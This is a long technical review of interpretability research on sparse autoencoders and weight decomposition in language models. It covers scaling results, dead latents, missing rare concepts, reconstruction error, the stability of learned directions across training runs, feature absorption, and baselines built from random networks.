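*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposed a way to avoid the large helper. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains something close to a sparse autoencoder alongside the weight parts. Each latent helps rebuild the residual stream and also switches one rank-one part on or off, so each part comes with a feature that indicates when the part is active.

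ASPD also replaces VPD's test on the final output with a local one. For a weight matrix W and input x, it minimises

|Wx − Σ g_c(V_c·x)U_c|²

where g_c is 1 if latent c is active and 0 otherwise. The training signal no longer has to pass back through all the later layers. A second term measures how well the latents rebuild the residual stream.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. All the methods trained on 2 billion tokens. One test was the intruder test, in which guessing scores 0.20. In another, they chose a feature from a separate sparse autoencoder and subtracted the parts that seemed to affect it most from the weights. They measured what share of the total change in features fell on the chosen one, then divided this by the share after subtracting random parts, so that 1 means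 no better than random:

| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder test, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder test, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

These are large improvements over VPD, but the edits are still far from precise. With ASPD, only about 5% of the total change in Qwen-3-8B fell on the chosen feature, compared with 2% for VPD. ASPD also has no consistent advantage over the transcoder.

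VPD may work better than these scores indicate. Cao and colleagues ran it with the same sparsity weight on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise that this weight often needs tuning. Ignoring importances of 0.1 or less raised VPD's intruder score from 0.37 to 0.53 on GPT-2 small, but only from 0.22 to 0.26 on Qwen-3-8B. Adding the local loss as well raised the Qwen score to 0.34, so local training seems to explain part of ASPD's advantage.

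Cao and colleagues fully decomposed only GPT-2 small, using 442,368 parts across 72 matrices. They tested the decomposition on the familiar sentences about two people, for which researchers had already identified the attention heads involved. Some of the parts ASPD found matched several of those heads' known roles. In a layer-8 head that helps the network avoid the repeated name, removing one pair of parts from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern the head relies on.

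ASPD achieves this by dropping two of VPD's four requirements. Its parts don't have to add up to the network's weights, and it doesn't train them to be removable in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added a random-mask version of the removal requirement to a transcoder, the transcoder's intruder score on Qwen-3-8B fell from 0.60 to 0.22. They still think the requirement is valuable because it should make edits more independent, but they leave adapting it to ASPD for future work.

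Without these requirements, it is less clear that the method decomposes the weights. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, in which the encoder rows are the reading directions and the decoder columns are the writing directions. A part that reproduces some of a matrix's behaviour on ordinary text may not be a piece of that matrix, so subtracting it from the weights could introduce a new change instead of removing something the network had learned.

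## What happened when sparse autoencoders were trained on large models

Researchers first showed that sparse autoencoders work on language models with at most a few hundred million parameters. In 2023 it was unclear whether the method would also work on a commercial model, or whether anyone could afford it. Anthropic published the first large test, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in May 2024 and reissued it in 2026.

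### Claude 3 Sonnet

The team trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, whose parameter count the company keeps secret. They chose the residual stream halfway through the model. It has fewer dimensions than the MLP layers, which makes training cheaper, and the team expected to find abstract features there. The design was the original one, with a ReLU and a penalty on total activity, but the dictionaries were far larger:

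| Latents | Share that never fired on 10 million tokens | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, meaning their squared error was at most 35% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

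The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fired on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Greek and Korean, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When the team held the latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model generated text describing itself as the bridge.

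Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It fired on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Holding it at a high value made the model produce an error message for correct code. When the code had a real bug, holding the latent at a large negative value made the model give the output that the corrected code would have produced.

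The team picked these latents to show that such latents exist. For a fairer sample, they had Claude 3 Opus write and test descriptions of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. The descriptions of latents did much better on average. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so those latents were not just copies of neurons. As in the one-layer network, the steering results are stronger evidence than the descriptions, but they cover only a few dozen latents out of millions.

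### GPT-4, and what a reconstruction leaves out

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a similar project at OpenAI. The largest autoencoder used the TopK design, had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. It reconstructed GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the model.

Replacing GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructions reduced the quality of its predictions to about that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

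The same autoencoder looks almost perfect on the usual score, 98.2%, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. For illustration, suppose a model's cross-entropy is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the activations are zero. A reconstruction that gives 2.18 then scores 98.2%, because it avoids all but 0.18 of a possible increase of 10. But zeroing the whole residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well, and among large models a difference of 0.18 can separate one generation from the next. Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of score for their one-layer network, so their 94.5% does not show that only 5.5% of what matters was missing.

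### Dead latents

A latent that never fires is called dead, and about two thirds of the latents in the largest Claude dictionary were dead. A dead latent stays dead because slightly changing its weights has no effect on the reconstruction of any input, so the gradient for those weights is zero.

Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. Two changes mostly solved this. They started each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so that every latent began by detecting the direction it writes. They also added a second loss,

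|e − ê|²

where e is the error left by the normal reconstruction and ê is an attempt to rebuild that error using only dead latents, typically the 512 that come closest to firing. This gives the dead latents a gradient and steers them towards whatever the dictionary is missing. It adds about 10% to the computing cost. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, only 7% of latents were dead.

The number of latents that count as dead also depends on the length and type of text used to test them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 10 million tokens of web text. In passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents never fired, compared with 5% in passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. On text closer to the training data, only 1% never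 fired, even in short passages, so some latents that appear dead on one kind of text do fire on another.

### What the scaling laws measure

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how the loss changes with model size, data or compute. Developers use scaling laws to plan large training runs from the results of small ones. The Anthropic team varied the number of latents and the number of training steps and kept the sparsity penalty fixed. Compute is proportional to the product of these two numbers. For each compute budget, the team looked for the combination with the lowest loss.

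The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same percentage. The best number of latents and of training steps also grew as power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to decide how long to train the largest dictionary.

Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents n and the number k active at a time, and trained each autoencoder until it stopped improving. For GPT-4 with k = 32, their formula works out at

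error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

where the error is the share of variance left unexplained. A dictionary of a million latents would have an error of 0.36 and one of 16 million an error of 0.30. The first term shrinks by only 11% each time the dictionary doubles, and halving it takes about 71 times as many latents. The second term doesn't shrink at all, so even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 20% unexplained. Allowing more active latents helps somewhat. With k = 128, the formula gives 0.23 for 16 million latents and a floor of 0.18.

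These are predictions from a fitted curve. Training the 16-million-latent autoencoder until it stopped improving would have taken more compute than the team had. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so going from one million latents to 16 million takes about six times as many tokens. Each token also takes 16 times as much compute, so the total compute is about 97 times as large.

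When sparse autoencoders were trained on models that shared GPT-4's design, those trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as the number of latents grew, though labelled probes showed the opposite trend.

### Why lower loss is only a proxy

Both teams wanted directions that people can understand and that the model uses, but the loss measures neither property. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could have a separate latent for every possible activation. The reconstruction would then be perfect and as sparse as possible, but the dictionary would be a list of activations with no structure.

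Real dictionaries are far from that limit, and within the usual range the proxy is somewhat useful. The Anthropic team found that dictionaries with lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents. But when they tried a different sparsity penalty, their proxy measures improved while the latents became harder to interpret, and they could not explain why. They also had no principled way to choose the weight of the sparsity penalty.

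Gao and colleagues therefore tried more direct tests, mostly on GPT-2 Small. One measured whether single latents could predict the answers to 61 labelled classification tasks, and another measured whether ablating a latent affected only a few output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both. Letting more latents fire at once made their effects on the output more specific but made the latents harder to describe by the words that trigger them, so the best level of sparsity depends on the test. When the team looked at random examples, they also found that many GPT-4 latents still responded to several unrelated things.

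In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that researchers still do not agree on how to measure the quality of an autoencoder. In their tests on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, wider dictionaries had lower error but about the same interpretability scores.

### Rare concepts go missing

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the Anthropic team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

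To find out which concepts get a latent, they took between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each occurred in the training data. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The point at which a concept had an even chance of getting one was slightly below

1 / (number of latents still in use)

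for all three dictionaries. With 12 million latents in use, a concept needs to occur about once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, one would expect to need about a billion working latents.

A dictionary's total number of latents can be misleading. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 12 times as many in use, so it reached concepts about 12 times as rare. Some of the additional latents divided existing concepts more finely. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. But the two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, which had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

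The reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for a New York City latent would not find one, and rare concepts may be the ones that matter when looking for unusual behaviour.

### The unexplained remainder

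Missing rare features could account for the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries grow, but not obviously for the constant in the scaling law. Gao and colleagues suggested that the constant might come from something like noise in the activations, which no dictionary of sparse features can capture.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction errors of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much of the error can be predicted by a linear function of the activation h. If a dictionary lacks a feature's direction d, the error contains roughly (h·d)d, which is a linear function of h, so missing features should leave an error that can be predicted this way.

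About half of the error was predictable in this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that larger dictionaries pick up missing features. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as a share of the original variance when dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Larger dictionaries also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

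Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. Those trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well than the others reconstructed the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret, so the unpredictable part probably contains few ordinary features that the original autoencoder missed. It still harmed the model's predictions, about as much as its size would suggest. Choosing the latents' strengths more carefully after training barely reduced it. Predicting it from reconstructions of earlier parts of the model reduced it more, which suggests that some of it has structure that a dictionary for one layer cannot express.

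Explained variance can understate how much an autoencoder leaves unexplained. A few activations in large models are far larger than the rest, often those at the first token of a text. If one activation in a thousand is 100 times as long as the others, it supplies 91% of the total squared length, and an autoencoder could score about 91% by reconstructing that one alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the usual figure with one for the content apart from these massive activations, across 44 published autoencoders. The correction is small for one Gemma 2 autoencoder, where the unexplained share rises from 22.6% to 23.8%. Its developers had already excluded special tokens such as the one that starts a text.

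### Larger models and smaller dictionaries

Since 2024, some developers have trained dictionaries for every layer of medium-sized models. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of these dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and those with a million exist for only four layers of each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of Qwen, covers every layer of seven Qwen models with dictionaries of up to 128,000 latents, almost none of which are dead. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. These dictionaries were trained on public data so that others can repeat the work.

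The interpretability company Goodfire trained autoencoders on an intermediate layer of Llama 3.3 70B, as described in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents its next project, the first autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step. According to the release notes, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, one was for general reasoning and the other for mathematics. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire extended this work to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

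| Model | Parameters | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | all |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | all 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | one |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | one |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | one |

Goodfire steered Kimi's written reasoning by turning sparse autoencoder latents up and down as the model wrote. This shows that a sparse autoencoder trained on a model of that size can produce usable directions. We can't tell from Goodfire's account how much of the model those directions cover, because it includes demonstrations but no measurements of error or missing concepts.

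The dictionaries that cover every layer are also far smaller than those of 2024. Each layer of Qwen3-8B, for example, has a dictionary of 65,536 latents. Nobody seems to have checked whether the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applies to these dictionaries, but if it does, one of that size would capture only concepts that come up at least about once in a short novel.

### What it costs

With one encoder row and one decoder column per latent, a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents for a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide has

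2 × 1,048,576 × 4,096 ≈ 8.6 billion

weights. Qwen3-8B has a residual stream of exactly this width, so a dictionary for just one layer would be about as large as the model. Dictionaries for all 36 layers would have 309 billion weights. The smaller ones in *Qwen-Scope* have 0.54 billion per layer, or 19 billion for the whole model, which is still more than twice the size of the model itself.

Without shortcuts, training the million-latent dictionary takes about as much compute per token as training an 8-billion-parameter language model. It is feasible because the dictionary needs far fewer tokens. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, while developers train language models on trillions.

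Sparsity can reduce the compute further. A training step involves six large multiplications, and only the encoder's forward pass has to include every latent, because finding the most active latents requires scoring them all. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, GPU programs that skip the inactive latents in the other five multiplications. With 32 of 1,048,576 latents active, the decoder then does 1/32,768 of the work. The encoder's forward pass takes as much compute as before, so the total falls by at most a factor of six.

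Sparse kernels don't make the dictionary smaller. At four bytes per weight, 8.6 billion weights take up 34 gigabytes, and training needs several times that much memory. Gao and colleagues had to split their largest autoencoder into 512 pieces. For dictionaries that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues report that sparse kernels make compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, but the number of weights still grows with the square.

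Training sparse autoencoders also requires running the model and recording its activations. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Gemma Scope 2 required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights, according to Google DeepMind (2025). In its post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has since made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

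Better engineering can considerably reduce the time needed to record activations. Goodfire adapted software built to serve models to many users at once, and recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens in about six hours on 80 GPUs. It estimates that a simpler approach would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware. The activations filled 33 terabytes. Describing latents is cheap by comparison. Paulo and colleagues estimate a cost of $200 per million latents, which would come to $6,800 for all 34 million in the largest Claude dictionary.

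None of these savings is close to enough for a complete dictionary. The Anthropic team thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. They judged that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had.

This is a judgement, since they had no estimate of how many features there are, but their frequency rule supports it. If each concept has to appear in the training data some fixed number of times, the tokens needed grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute per token grows in proportion too, so total compute grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times the compute for one layer, and a sixfold saving from sparse kernels would make little difference.

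Both the Anthropic and OpenAI teams suggested dividing the dictionary into groups and running only a few groups on each input, which would reduce the compute needed for the encoder's first pass. A more radical option is to build the concepts in while training the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and found that the drop in performance stayed small and fixed across a thousandfold range of compute. However, their method starts from a library of about 33,000 concepts and cannot be applied to an already trained model.

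## Whether the directions found belong to the network

A more complete dictionary is worth training only if the network uses the directions in it. A low loss does not show this, because dictionaries with very different directions can have almost the same loss. A language model has no planted features to check the directions against, so the evidence is indirect.

### When only one dictionary fits the data

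Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that under some conditions only one dictionary fits the activations. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most k out of m feature directions, and that no two combinations of k features give the same activation. Given enough samples, any dictionary of m latents that reconstructs each activation exactly from at most k latents must contain the true directions, though their order, length and sign may differ.

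The proof is simple for k = 1, where one sample per feature is enough. Each activation lies along one feature direction, so a dictionary that may use only one latent must have a latent along that line.

For larger k, one version of the theorem requires k + 1 random samples of every set of k features. Five features with two active form ten pairs, so 30 samples are enough. With 16,384 features and 64 active, as in a fairly small dictionary for GPT-2 Small, it requires about 10¹⁸² samples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but ordinary text will never contain most of these sets of 64 features.

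Exact reconstruction is also unrealistic, since autoencoders for large models leave a sizeable error. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) guarantees approximately the right directions even with noise, but only if the combinations are varied enough.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a similar result for autoencoders with low error whose latents overlap little when they fire together. The result requires fewer combinations, but for any two features there must be a pair of inputs that contain one each and have no feature in common. Hierarchies break this condition. For example, a text about a poodle is also about a dog, so it shares the feature "dog" with every other text about dogs. Such hierarchies are very common in language, so this may be the most doubtful of the conditions.

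An autoencoder may find the right directions but give the features the wrong strengths. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share weights and have no offsets. They found that it generally fails to recover the features fully unless they are extremely sparse. In their version of the earlier triangle, features with true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0.

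### Training the same autoencoder twice

All these theorems describe good solutions, and gradient descent may not reach one. A direct test is to train several autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

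Each latent in one dictionary was paired with a different latent in the other to give the highest average cosine. A latent counted as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) in each case. Only 42% of the latents were shared. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

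Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting which texts activated it. Its cosine similarity with the latent paired with it in the second run was only 0.10. The citation latent may still be a genuine feature that the second dictionary missed, as the Claude dictionaries missed many London boroughs. So a latent without a match isn't necessarily spurious, though the disagreement does show that no single dictionary lists every feature.

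Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. Their test was looser, because it ignored the encoder and let several latents match the same latent in another run. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

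Removing the unstable latents damaged the network's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio the team chose because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

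Although the directions changed from run to run, they mostly lay in the same lower-dimensional region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because each run found roughly the same plane but divided it differently. The experiment shows that crowding can cause instability, but it does not show that crowding causes all the instability in GPT-2.

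### Making agreement a goal

One reply is that better training can make runs agree. Nelson and colleagues report that Song and colleagues (2025) argued that TopK autoencoders already have stable dictionaries, as measured by the average cosine between matched latents. Nelson and colleagues got an average of 0.81 for TopK on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents. This contradicts Paulo and Belrose's result less than it seems to, because many latents can fall below 0.7 even when the average is 0.81, and the dictionary was an eighth the size of Paulo and Belrose's.

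Nelson and colleagues then tried three changes, each added to the one before. They let latents take negative values, penalised overlap between latents that fire together, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. They measured the agreement between directions, and also the overlap in firing, which is the share of latents active in either run that were active in both:

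| Version | Directions, planted features | Firing, planted features | Directions, Pythia-160M | Firing, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full set of changes worked almost perfectly on planted features but gave the least agreement on the language model, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error there. The planted features could have negative strengths, which an ordinary TopK autoencoder cannot represent, so the artificial test favoured the new design.

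The original design, a ReLU with a penalty on total activity, is much more consistent. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of its latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable. But it explained 83% of the variance, while TopK explained 89% with about the same number of active latents.

Researchers can also use agreement between runs to select latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires many training runs, which take little compute for GPT-2 Small but a lot for a model that needs millions of latents per layer.

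Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a penalty that favours merged features favours them in every run. All the runs could therefore find "green circle" when the network uses "green" and "circle" as separate features.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the directions too. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. For example, the smallest Claude dictionary had one San Francisco latent and the largest had eleven. Neither version is obviously the right one. Leask and colleagues, cited by Paulo and Belrose, trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first and found that it could break latents down into more specific parts. The directions in a dictionary of any size are therefore not necessarily the smallest units.

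Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose illustrate it with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The first latent should also fire on "lion", but it may not, because the second already encodes the starting letter.

The sparsity penalty favors merging "starts with L" into a "lion" latent, just as it favors other merged latents. Suppose the network represents "starts with L" and "lion" along perpendicular unit directions s and t, and both are present at strength 1 in the word "lion". A "lion" latent that points along s + t can reconstruct that activation alone, at a lower penalty than two correct latents. The encoder for the "starts with L" latent can then read along s − t, which gives 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly with the same number of latents.

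The first latent now looks like a detector for words starting with L, but it has exceptions that its description doesn't mention. Anyone using it as a monitor would miss them, and the reconstruction error wouldn't reveal them.

Matryoshka autoencoders try to fix this by training a series of nested dictionaries, so the first group of latents has to rebuild the activation without help from the later, more specific ones. This pushes general latents to fire wherever they apply. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition should avoid splitting because its unneeded parts must be removable in any combination. If two parts were copies of one computation for different contexts, leaving the unneeded copy switched on would apply the computation twice. They found less splitting than in transcoders, although separate runs of their method agree only partly.

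### Networks that have learned nothing

Latents from the one-layer network with shuffled weights were easy to describe, although that network had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues looked for the same problem in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), the current version of the paper on random transformers mentioned earlier. They compared trained models with untrained ones and with models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers on the same scale.

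A language model described the latents and then used its descriptions to identify the tokens on which they fired. In many settings, its scores on this task were similar for trained and random networks, and so were the reconstruction measures. But when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, the description scores fell almost to chance.

This suggests that the random networks passed on structure already present in the text. If the input is a sparse sum of token directions, x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂) + …, which is just as sparse. An autoencoder can recover those directions correctly without finding anything the network learned. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random nonlinear layers may preserve or even increase the sparsity.

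Other measurements do separate trained networks from random ones. Latents from random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that were stable fell sharply when they randomised GPT-2 Small, even though descriptions of the latents could still score well. The board-game scores also separated the two, but Heap and colleagues point out that useful concepts in a board game need not be rare, so sparsity in the input helps less there.

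Defenders of autoencoders accept the result but dispute what it implies. A comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* relays the view of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers that the method of writing and scoring descriptions explains part of the result. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. Description scores have a similar weakness for ordinary neurons. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found many neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose descriptions predicted their activity well, even though the neurons also fired strongly on unrelated text.

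### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one baseline, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In a softer version, they let each direction turn but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher.

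A fully trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, while the softer baseline explained 79% and the one with fixed random directions explained 58%. The gaps were smaller on other tests. The softer baseline's descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for those of the fully trained autoencoder. When a single latent had to predict a label such as sentiment, fixed random directions did as well as trained ones, with an accuracy of 0.70.

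Another test was to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Full training scored 0.72 to 0.74 and fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The softer baseline's best score was 0.78.

The softer baseline is much less random than it sounds. Among 73,728 evenly spread random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given target typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction toward the target as far as the rule allows raises the cosine to about 0.67, almost enough to count as a match in the repeat-run studies. The baseline's high scores are therefore compatible with the autoencoder having learned real features.

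The fixed directions are a stricter control, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Their success at predicting labels is weak evidence about the directions, because that test uses only how active the latents are, which depends on a trained encoder. The editing test also involves learning which latents to swap, so part of its score may come from that search. Causal alignment in untrained networks has the same problem.

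Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders. Chanin's audit of a standard set of tests, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports that criticism. Two of the measures were too unreliable to use at their standard settings, and the others varied more than expected when Chanin repeated them on the same autoencoder.

### Which problems grow with size

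Merged features, unstable directions and low description quality all appear in small networks, so network size is not their only cause. Tests with planted features also show that the early successes came from easy conditions. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had used two features per dimension, with about five active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, with about 20 active at a time, and made their frequencies very uneven, as in real text. Four designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

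When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none, so crowding alone does not make recovery impossible. The test may also be harder than recovering features from a real model. The number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of m grows in proportion to k ln(m/k). In this test, k ln(m/k) is about 101 and the space has 100 dimensions. For a Gemma dictionary with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, it is about 980 and the space has 2,304 dimensions. This comparison assumes the model has no more features than the dictionary has latents.

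For agreement between runs, the trend depends on the study. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had a smaller share of latents in common. Agreement was lowest in the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, at 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. They used a larger dictionary for the larger model, so this figure cannot separate the two effects. Gerasimov and colleagues varied dictionary size within each model, with these results for a middle layer:

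| Model | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 45% | 43% | 8% | 5% |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 32% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 56% | 48% | 1% | 2% |

The stable share fell in all three of these cases, though it rose in some other layers. The much larger Gemma model was the most consistent of the three, so these results are not evidence that larger models are inherently less stable. But larger models do need larger dictionaries, which may indirectly reduce agreement.

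According to Paulo and Belrose, absorption also increases with dictionary size, because a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can activate in place of general ones. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement between runs, because longer training increases both absorption and agreement.

Trained networks are harder to tell from random ones in larger models. Heap and colleagues found that random networks got relatively low description scores at 70 million parameters, but that the gap between random and trained networks had narrowed at 6.9 billion. They used larger dictionaries for the larger models, and they suspect that the more specific latents in these dictionaries are easier to describe. A description score that is some evidence of learning in a small model may therefore be much weaker evidence in a large one.

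## Concepts and reasoning that do not fit one direction in one layer

A sparse autoencoder gives each concept one direction at one point in the network. This description is wrong for some concepts, however good the autoencoder is. A concept may take up several dimensions, or several layers may each contribute part of it. A model that reasons in writing also spreads its computation over thousands of tokens.

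### Concepts arranged in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They called a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they can vary independently, so two separate directions describe them well. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible heights, so the two coordinates are not independent.

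To find such features, they grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

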